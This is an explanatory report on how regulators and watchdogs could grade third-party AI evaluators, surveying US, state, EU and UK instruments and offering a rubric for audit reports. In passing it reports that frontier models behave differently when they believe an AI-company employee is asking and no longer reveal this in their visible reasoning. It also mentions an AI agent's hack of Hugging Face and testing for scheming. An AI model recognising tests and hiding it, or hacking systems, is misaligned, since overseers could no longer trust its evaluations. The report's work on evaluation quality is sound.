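# Rating Systems for Third-Party AI Evaluators

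## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and what would it mean to rate them?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems, or examines the companies that build them, without being part of those companies. It reports to people who cannot inspect the systems or companies themselves, such as customers deciding whether to buy, insurers setting premiums, regulators and the public. In a rating system for evaluators, a regulator, certifying body or watchdog (the "rater") grades the evaluators so that someone reading a safety report knows how much to rely on it.

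Demand for outside evaluation is growing faster than agreement about who should do it. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House accord behind that deadline leaves open who qualifies as an auditor. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and has a stake in the answer.)

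### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluators of the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems are small specialist groups. METR, a non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, SecureBio for biological risks, and the company Irregular for hacking ability. Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

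A much larger commercial trade surrounds them, and most of it deals with ordinary business uses of AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent third parties were only a small part of it. The British Standards Institution, a standards and testing body, checks clients' algorithms and datasets for a fee. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Accounting and security firms are entering the market as well. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a package that combines a conventional examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, and includes retesting every quarter.

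Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a July 2026 set of interviews with practitioners, describes two communities that have had little contact. One understands assurance, including independence, evidence, and taking responsibility for a written opinion, while the other understands how AI systems fail and how to detect those failures. A rater staffed entirely from one community would probably overrate evaluators with the same background.

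### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing a company

People use "audit" for almost any of this work. Patrick Sullivan of the security and compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "AI audit" had become so loaded that it was nearly impossible to know what a speaker meant. Asking what the evaluator is examining helps clarify the term.

In testing, the evaluator examines the AI system itself, by setting it tasks or attacking its safeguards, and records what happens. The British and American government institutes do this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour a tester provokes is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so a clean result may mean that the system is safe or that nobody tried hard enough to make it fail.

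In verification, the evaluator checks whether a developer's claim is true. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed the report's method and evidence. METR also read the unredacted text, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

An audit of a company examines the whole organisation, including its records, its security, who can stop a release and whether they ever do. One example is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certifying body examines the company's management of AI, not the behaviour of any one model, so a company could hold the certificate while its newest model misbehaved. Deeper audits were still an aspiration at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they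 defined it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, divides the field another way. Some evaluators generate facts, as a security tester does by breaking into a network. Others analyse existing evidence, most of it from the developer, and judge what conclusions it supports. Shlegeris thinks the skills differ so much that one organisation may have no good reason to do both. If that is right, a rater would have to grade each kind of work separately. A single grade would mislead, because an evaluator that is excellent at breaking safeguards may be mediocre at judging an overall risk argument.

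The purpose of an assessment also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists three functions of outside assessment: confirming the developer's own work, studying the same question with independent methods, and supplementing the developer's staff with extra expertise. The third is useful, but a rater should not count it as an independent check, because the evaluator is working as part of the developer's team.

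### Why outsiders cannot judge the work

Shea Brown, who founded the assurance firm BABL AI, sympathises with buyers, who Brown told Fathom "can't really tell who's legitimate" or which firms are competent. An impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show that someone has ever done an evaluation. Large companies deal with this by turning to one of a few well-known firms, which doesn't help good newcomers and may overrate a well-known firm whose standards have slipped.

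Third-party AI evaluation is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the customer cannot judge even after paying for it. A diner can judge a restaurant by the end of the meal, but someone who reads a clean safety report learns only that the evaluator found nothing. A lazy evaluator would report that about nearly any system, so the reader cannot tell its report from a superb evaluator's report on a sound system.

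Suppose, for illustration, that one system in five has a material deficiency, a flaw serious enough to change a reasonable decision about relying on it. A careful evaluator finds 90% of these flaws (its detection rate), a careless one finds 30%, and neither raises false alarms. The careful evaluator gives a clean report to 82% of the systems it sees and the careless one to 94%, so their output looks rather similar from the outside. But a clean report from the careful evaluator lowers the chance of a hidden flaw from 20% to about 2.4%, while one from the careless evaluator lowers it only to about 15%. A reader who thinks either evaluator equally likely to have written the report would put the chance at about 9%, and so loses much of the benefit of the careful evaluator's extra work.

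Readers usually can't check how an evaluator worked, mostly because the work is confidential. Evaluators of frontier systems nearly always work under private contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published safety documents often leave out the methods and sometimes even the evaluator's name. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since details of a safeguard can help people who want to break it. But when an evaluator draws a public conclusion from private evidence, such as "we saw the records and things look all right", readers can rely only on the evaluator's competence and honesty, so they especially need information about the evaluator in these cases.

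Judging evaluators by what happens later is not much better. A serious flaw may cause no harm for years, and some harms build up slowly. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gave Fathom the example of social media, where firms optimised for short-term results and the damage came later. Developers also keep changing their systems, so when one fails, it may be hard to tell whether the evaluator missed the flaw or the developer introduced it after the evaluation. And when an evaluator finds a flaw that the developer quietly fixes before release, outsiders see no sign of the evaluator's good work.

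Safety claims about AI usually rest on developers' own tests or on vendors the developers select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* describes this as the only arrangement, but CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without relying on the company's private information. Developers can also support evaluators indirectly. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, yet its inquiry into an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used credits that OpenAI paid for, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

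The developer often has the best view of how good an evaluator is, but has reasons both for and against hiring a strict one. It gains if somebody catches a dangerous flaw before customers do, but it also gains from a quick, cheap, favourable report if buyers and insurers treat all reports alike. An insurer that offers a discount for any "audited" model, without asking who did the audit, rewards developers for choosing the least demanding evaluator. Sullivan argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

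Brown, Sullivan and Desai all sell assurance, and established sellers have an interest in saying that trust is lacking. But people with less to gain have reached a similar view. The UK government called the quality of the goods and services in this market "currently unclear" and found it hard to establish what existing certificates for practitioners were worth. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and the work as largely ad hoc. The UK roadmap does not measure how much evaluators differ in skill, however, and the case for ratings depends on those differences being large.

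### Accreditation, licensing and rating

An accreditor makes a yes-or-no decision about whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent enough to do a given kind of work. In Britain, the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. A licensing authority decides whether an organisation or a person may legally do the work, as with dentists and lawyers. Accreditation and licensing often go together, but a firm may hold an accreditation in a market where nobody needs a licence. A rater assesses how well the organisation does the work, compared with its rivals and with its own past, and updates the rating regularly.

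(Several well-known ratings in AI safety, such as those from the group SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, grade developers. They are not ratings of evaluators.)

A rating mostly adds information about how evaluators differ above the pass mark. With the made-up numbers from earlier, if an accreditor could somehow require a detection rate of at least 50%, the careless evaluator would fail. But an evaluator that finds 60% of flaws would hold the same certificate as one that finds 90%, even though the chance of a hidden flaw after a clean report is about 9% for the weaker evaluator and 2.4% for the stronger. The weaker evaluator would also have little reason to improve, since it has already passed.

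A rating can also track whether an evaluator gets worse over time, as staff leave and methods that worked on last year's models stop working. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. For instance, they are more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the effect was small on average, but that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. An evaluator certified before anyone knew this might still be running tests that a model can recognise as tests.

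Rating evaluators also carries risks. Once a measure brings rewards, people tend to work towards it at the expense of whatever it was supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Ratings can be falsely precise, because many evaluators have completed only a few substantial assessments and small differences between their scores would largely reflect luck. A grade can confuse skill with access, meaning what the developer let the evaluator see and use. A strong team with two weeks and a public interface may find less than a weaker team with six months and the internal records. Developers could use a clean report from a highly rated evaluator to deflect criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

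Another objection is that rating evaluators now would be premature. The UK government considered accrediting assurance firms and concluded that the market was too immature to get the full benefit, partly because few suitable technical standards exist. That seems to count even more strongly against ratings, since grading finely is harder than setting a minimum. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want funders to pay now for public analysis of auditors' quality, to put soft pressure on auditors until an official "auditor of auditors" exists. The two positions are closer than they look, because a watchdog can publish a rough grade, labeled as rough, without any legal power. It does need evidence about how evaluators work, though, and contracts keep most of that confidential.

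### Four things a rater could grade

The first criterion is the quality of an evaluator's published reasoning, meaning whether a reader can follow it from evidence to conclusion, including the methods, the assumptions and the version of the system tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) thinks assessors should disclose all three. This criterion covers only the published part of the process. The second, the thoroughness of the evaluator's methods, covers the rest of the process and its inputs, such as staff, time, computing power and access. The third, the evaluator's record in finding material deficiencies, is the only one that measures outcomes, including what the evaluator caught, what it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. The fourth, feedback from developers and academics, is the opinion of people who either watched the evaluator at work or know the subject well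 enough to criticise the result.

Buyers and insurers ultimately care about outcomes, and a rater who could observe outcomes promptly and in full would have little use for the other three criteria. But flaws surface late and often in private, so the rater has to use reasoning, methods and opinion as indirect signs of how many flaws an evaluator is likely to catch, even though an evaluator can make any of these look better without catching more flaws.

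## Do current laws and proposals grade evaluators or only admit them?

No law, accord or standard in force in December 2026 grades AI evaluators, on these four criteria or any others. Some instruments let the developer pick its own evaluator. Others require evaluators to qualify, through means such as a licence, a register or an accreditation, and treat all who qualify alike. These requirements differ considerably, though, and one or two would give a regulator most of the evidence it needs to grade evaluators.

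| Instrument | Who decides who may evaluate | What an evaluator must show | How approval is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Each developer | Independence, which the accord leaves undefined | There is no approval to lose |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of CAISI | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | The Director must revoke the licence on any of seven grounds |
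| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Each developer | Independence | No state licence to lose |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | State Government Operations Agency | Registration, with standards still to come | A firm off the register may not offer audits |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | Nobody yet; a commission is studying licences | Not settled | Not settled |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Each developer, if it wants an evaluator | Nothing | There is no approval to lose |
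| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Each developer, which answers to the EU's AI Office | Expertise, evaluation skill and security | No register to be struck from |
| UK assurance roadmap (policy) | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (standard) | National accreditor, such as UKAS | Competence, impartiality and enough audit time | The accreditor suspends or withdraws accreditation |
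| AEF-1 (standard) | Evaluator and developer, job by job | Independence, access and transparency | There is no approval to lose |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord has four layers: the developer's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. It creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

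The deadlines followed in December. Each developer is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards cover the developer's internal controls, not the auditor, so a developer can hire an auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check against. An auditor hired that early might well help draft the standards, and Desai warns that an evaluator who helped design a set of controls may not be objective about them.

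The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, independence, or a conflict of interest. But its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under audit may write the first working definition of a qualified auditor.

The board committee could do some rating in private. It receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor on the same controls, so it can notice when one finds a serious flaw the other missed. But it has little reason to publish the comparison, and a customer will learn only that the developer has an auditor.

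### The draft federal licence

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme so far. The discussion draft, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) twice a year. Each developer would choose its IVO from those licensed by the Director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre.

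An applicant would send the Director a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it would get deficiencies corrected, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Director could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must happen in certain ways, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or evading human control. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

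It would be hard for the Director to judge whether a set of methods is good enough before the applicant has used it on anyone under the scheme. The judgement is also mainly about a plan. The draft allows the Director to add a requirement about staff, but without one, an applicant with a well-written plan and inexperienced staff could pass.

The grounds for losing a licence are closer to a rating. Some concern honesty and independence, such as a misleading plan or new ties to the industry. But the Director would also have to revoke the licence if technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have achieved acceptable mitigation. That last ground tests the evaluator's record, which no other American instrument in the table does.

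This test is crude because it depends on failures and ignores how much work the evaluator did. With the made-up numbers from the previous section, the careful evaluator (which finds 90% of flaws) passes a flawed system in 2% of its assessments, and the careless one (which finds 30%) does so in 14%. Suppose the careful evaluator does 24 assessments and the careless one does two. The careful evaluator then has a 38% chance of having passed at least one flawed system, against 26% for the careless one. If a single miss were enough for revocation, the better evaluator would be more likely to lose its licence. To compare them fairly, a rater would need to know what share of flaws each one missed.

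The draft would give the Director good material for working that out. Each audit report must be signed by a senior official of the IVO and describe its scope, the materials reviewed, the methods and any limits on access, so the Director could tell a weak evaluator from one that the developer had given too little access. If the IVO learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Director could also order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a different IVO did the extra audit with the same access, this would be re-performance, one of the most direct ways to check an evaluator's work. The draft also has panels of outside experts to advise on granting and revoking licences, the closest it comes to feedback from academics.

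Hardly any of this would reach the public, because the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and CAISI would publish only summaries of aggregate findings. CAISI could know that one licensed evaluator was much better than another, while developers, insurers and customers would see only that both were licensed. Requiring CAISI to publish its findings on each evaluator would reveal the difference without requiring it to collect more evidence.

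The courts wouldn't do much to separate careful evaluators from careless ones either. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The reason for the immunity is that few small evaluators could survive a lawsuit over a disaster. But a merely careless evaluator would owe the victims nothing, so deterring carelessness would depend almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence.

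The audit provisions would also expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits could come as late as the end of the first year, which would leave time for about five rounds. If the law covered six developers, there would be about 30 audits, or six each for five evaluators sharing them equally. If one system in five had a material deficiency, each evaluator would encounter about one, which is too few to rank evaluators on that record alone.

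Part of the draft has since become a bill. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

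### State laws

Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition campaigns for such laws. It offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.)

Illinois went furthest in requiring audits. SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. The coalition describes no state licence for the auditor. That makes Illinois weak at screening auditors, but its publication rule could help a rater more than a licence would, because a watchdog can compare the reasoning in published audits without anyone's permission. How much it can compare will depend on how detailed the published versions are.

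California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verification organisations. Buyers can use a register to see who is in the market, and regulators can use it to find whom to contact. Until the standards exist, a listing is little evidence of a firm's quality, and buyers may read more into it than they should.

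Virginia has so far commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how to license independent auditors, and legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, often grouped with these laws, does less about evaluators. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, so it has no test of who may be one. Its incident reports could still help a rater, since a serious incident at a developer that recently received a clean report from an evaluator is a reason to re-examine that report.

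A federal law could displace some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act has a three-year clause preempting state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on what happens after deployment. Because an audit of a frontier developer covers both, courts would probably have to decide whether the clause applies to Illinois's audits.

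### Europe, Britain and the international standard

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to use independent external evaluators. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these conditions and explains its choice to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office can question the explanation but keeps no list of approved evaluators.

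The code also lets a developer go without an external evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception gives developers some reason to define "qualified" strictly, because a stricter definition makes it easier to report that nobody met it.

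Britain's roadmap instead starts with individuals. The government decided it was too early to accredit assurance firms, so it chose to work towards professional certification for the people who do the work, with a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification could help a buyer who otherwise has only a LinkedIn profile to go on. But it wouldn't reveal whether a firm had given its certified staff two weeks for a job that needs three months.

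ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the most developed of the three admission schemes and the narrowest. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A national accreditor such as UKAS examines the certifying body, which examines the developer. The certifying body must show that its auditors are competent in AI, that it is impartial, and that it allows enough time for each audit.

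Accreditors review a certifying body's paperwork, watch its staff conduct audits, and return at intervals to check again. They can also suspend or withdraw accreditation. They therefore learn a good deal about quality, but they publish only who is accredited and for what, so a certifying body that barely passed looks the same as the best one. The standard covers the certification of management systems, not the testing of models.

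### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard, AEF-1, that deals more directly with testing models. It sets minimum conditions for calling an assessment independent, covering the evaluator's independence from the developer, the access it gets, and transparency about how the assessment was done.

These conditions mostly cover the terms of an evaluation rather than the evaluator's ability. An evaluator with poor technical staff could meet all of them, and an excellent one could fail because a developer refused access. No outside body checks evaluators against AEF-1 or disqualifies them. The members also benefit from these conditions, since more access and more freedom to publish make their own work easier and more influential.

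A rater can still use AEF-1 to filter assessments before grading evaluators. If an assessment met AEF-1's conditions, the rater can reasonably hold the evaluator responsible for what it missed. If it didn't, the developer may have caused a poor result, and the rater should either set the assessment aside or judge the evaluator on whether it told readers about the assessment's limits.

### The proposals closest to a rating

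*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, makes three recommendations that go beyond admitting evaluators, though none is in force.

One is the public analysis of auditors' quality mentioned earlier. A watchdog could check whether an evaluator's conclusions follow from its evidence and, where two evaluators have tested the same model, compare their findings. But a detailed report gives critics far more to criticize than a one-page report does, so the watchdog will penalize open evaluators unless it also marks evaluators down for disclosing little.

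Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An inspector with legal powers can read the evaluator's working files, which solves the confidentiality problem that a watchdog can't solve. The inspector can see how long the tests ran, who ran them, and whether a worrying result disappeared between the draft and the final report. Inspection isn't itself a grade, because an inspector may tell only the evaluator that an audit rested on too little evidence. It begins to work as a rating once the inspector publishes findings that name the evaluators and selects audits in a way that makes them comparable.

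The paper's third suggestion is tiered accreditation, which would approve evaluators for specific levels of work. An evaluator might qualify to run short tests through a public interface but not to lead an audit that relies on internal records and offers readers more assurance. This is the simplest of the three suggestions to add to an existing licensing scheme, and it would stop a firm from using approval for easy work to sell hard work. However, it would not measure how well an evaluator does the work it is approved for.

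Together, these proposals would produce evidence on published reasoning, methods and possibly missed deficiencies, but none combines the four criteria into a grade.

### Should a regulator stop at accreditation?

One argument for admitting evaluators without grading them is that only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. If the law requires audits and one of those organisations gets a poor grade, developers may have no better evaluator available, so the grade would change nothing except perhaps to make good people less willing to work there. The rater would also have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists, leaving fewer of them to do audits.

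The other main argument against grading is that the science of evaluation is still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that measure what the assessor intends is still notoriously hard, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A rater who graded thoroughness today would partly be grading how closely an evaluator's methods resemble the ones popular this year. An evaluator with an unusual but better method could lose marks for using it, and might drop it.

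That second argument is weaker than it looks, because it also counts against accreditation. Under the Great American AI Act, the Director would have to decide whether an applicant's methods are adequate to ensure acceptable risk, which means judging how much detection is enough. A rater comparing evaluators doesn't have to make that judgment. If two evaluators examine the same model with the same access, and one finds three serious flaws that the other missed, the rater can tell which did better on that job. Grading is harder than setting a minimum when a field agrees on what the minimum should be, but AI evaluation has no such agreement yet.

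The shortage of evaluators is a better objection, at least to fine grades, but it also makes a licence hard to enforce. Suppose there are four licensed evaluators and one does mediocre work. Revoking its licence would remove a quarter of the evaluators while every developer still has to be audited. Most regulators would hesitate to do that, and the mediocre evaluator would know it. A critical public report is a smaller penalty, so a regulator is more likely to use it. With four evaluators, nobody needs letter grades or decimal points. The rater could publish two pages on each, with the evidence and a rough overall judgement.

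A regulator could reasonably use a pass-or-fail test to admit evaluators and also grade them. Independence, security and honest disclosure of limits suit the test, since partial honesty isn't enough, while skill suits a grade because it varies by degree.

Audit firm executives have been prominent in calling for rules, and some rules would benefit their firms more than others. Requiring assessors to be accredited would favour Desai's company, Schellman, which already offers accredited services, over unaccredited newcomers, whereas published grades could hurt its reputation. Sullivan, who called for rules for auditors in a Federal News Network commentary, has a similar interest through A-LIGN. Their interest doesn't make them wrong about the gap in the accord. Desai also wants independent quality review of assessors, which goes further than accreditation alone, though customers would learn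 much more if the reviewers published their findings on each firm.

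## How can an evaluator's published reasoning be graded?

A watchdog could start grading published reasoning now, because it needs only the evaluators' reports and a few people able to follow them. The grader checks whether a careful reader could get from the evidence to the conclusion, and where that reader would get stuck. This is separate from checking whether the conclusion is true, because an evaluator that calls every model safe will usually be right if most models are safe, even if it reasons badly.

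### What to look for in a report

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model "does not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons". The grader first checks whether the report specifies which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how much help would count as meaningful. The grader then checks the scope. If the evaluator tested written answers but not images, the report has to state this, or readers will assume the result covers both. The report should also state what access the evaluator had, and for how long.

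The evidence needs enough detail for a reader to weigh it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site from the AAIMES Network, an international group of public AI testing bodies, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. It also helps to know whether anyone else got the same result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, labels each score with who reported it and whether another party has reported it too.

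Graders should spend most of their time on the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. A low score on a biology quiz supports the claim about novices only if the quiz covers what novices lack and the low score has no better explanation. The model might have refused to answer, or the evaluator might have written poor prompts. In a good report, the evaluator names these rival explanations, explains how far the evidence rules them out, and states how confident they are in the conclusion.

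Finally, the grader checks whether the evaluator says what would change the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under it, evaluators report what results would have led to a different conclusion and whether they recorded this before seeing the results. Without such a record, an evaluator that gets an alarming score can decide afterwards that the test was too easy to matter. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a reporting template based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, adds an expiry condition, which lists events, such as further training, after which readers should stop relying on the findings.

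In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues similarly describe an ideal report as one that sets out its scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance. As a practical test, they suggest that another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

### What studies of real reports found

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what was evaluated (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluator was chosen and paid. None of the reports gave an expiry condition.

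Thirteen of those 20 reports came from developers and averaged 0.80. The other seven, from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes, averaged about 0.97, which is only slightly higher. All seven scored zero on integrity, even though independence is these organisations' main selling point. The sample is small and ends in early 2025, and at least one of these evaluators has since become much more open about its terms, as the worked example below shows.

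*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The comparison used 23 criteria. At least one report partly met each of 16 of them, but no report met the other seven, which included full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of what results would have overturned the conclusion. All three reports came from developers, so the comparison is better evidence of what graders can find with such a standard than of how outside evaluators perform.

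The largest study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored how much detail reports gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of this gap reflects how the two groups entered the sample. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, but they gave a developer's report zero on any subject it left out. They also excluded joint evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo, the work that a rater of frontier evaluators would most want to grade.

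### A short rubric

A grade is easier to defend if the rater has written down in advance what earns it. For each criterion, STREAM lists a minimum that earns half a point and further details that earn the full point. The rubric below applies the same idea to a whole report.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reader can't tell what the evaluator tested | Clear, except for the system version or a key term | Names the version, and evidence could show the claim to be false |
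| Scope | Missing | What the evaluator covered | Also what it left out, and why |
| Access and terms | Missing | General description | What it saw, what it saw only in summary, and the developer's control over publication |
| Evidence | Conclusions only | Main results, some with too little detail to weigh | Source and uncertainty of every main result |
| Steps | Conclusion doesn't follow | Conclusion follows if the reader grants an important unsupported step | Support for every important step |
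| Rival explanations | None | Some named | The most plausible ones, and how far the evidence rules them out |
| Confidence | Missing | Words with no defined meaning | A number or defined scale for each main conclusion |
| What would change the conclusion | Missing | General conditions | Specific results, recorded before testing |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good report to try this on because it is short and unusually frank. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It relied partly on its own tests of the model and partly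 on the lack of credible public reports, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The review scores 2 on claim, on scope, and on access and terms. METR states each claim it judges, notes that it did not review Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and lists the private material it received. It also discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

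METR also does well on rival explanations and deserves a 2. It points out that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff to play down the model's abilities. Anthropic had also gone back to the five people whose first answers implied more risk, which could have put pressure on them. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but says it saw only summaries of those conversations.

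The other four items earn 1 each. On evidence, METR says that examples of the model's mistakes partly persuaded it, but it doesn't describe them. On confidence, it defines its labels for the problems it found, but doesn't say how low a "very low" risk is. It says it would have asked Anthropic for much more without outside evidence, but it doesn't name a test result that would reverse its view.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that progress in AI research gives early warning of progress in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR agrees that the risk is very low in *any* field, but says it lacks the expertise to investigate this claim closely. For those fields it seems to rely heavily on the absence of public reports, and people automating weapons research would be unlikely to report it publicly.

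The total is 12 out of 16. Another grader could reasonably give 11, because METR considers rival explanations for Anthropic's survey results but not for the absence of public reports.

### Do graders agree?

A one-point difference between graders on a single report hardly matters, but if graders often differ, an evaluator's grade will depend on who read its work. A rater can test for this by having two people grade the same reports separately and comparing their scores before the two discuss them.

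Suppose two graders each pass or fail 50 reports. Both pass 30, both fail 8, and they disagree on the other 12, each passing six that the other fails. They agree on 38 of 50, or 76%. This is not strong evidence of careful grading, because two people who pass most reports will agree often even if they hardly read them.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

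Each grader passed 36 of the 50 reports (72%) and failed the other 28%. If they had assigned those grades at random, both would have passed a report 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8% of the time and both would have failed it 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 59.7%, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597), or about 0.40. Chance alone would produce about 30 agreements, and the graders agreed on 38 reports, so they reached only eight of the 20 possible agreements beyond chance.

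Fifty reports is also a small sample. The usual approximation gives this kappa a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the graders might be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good.

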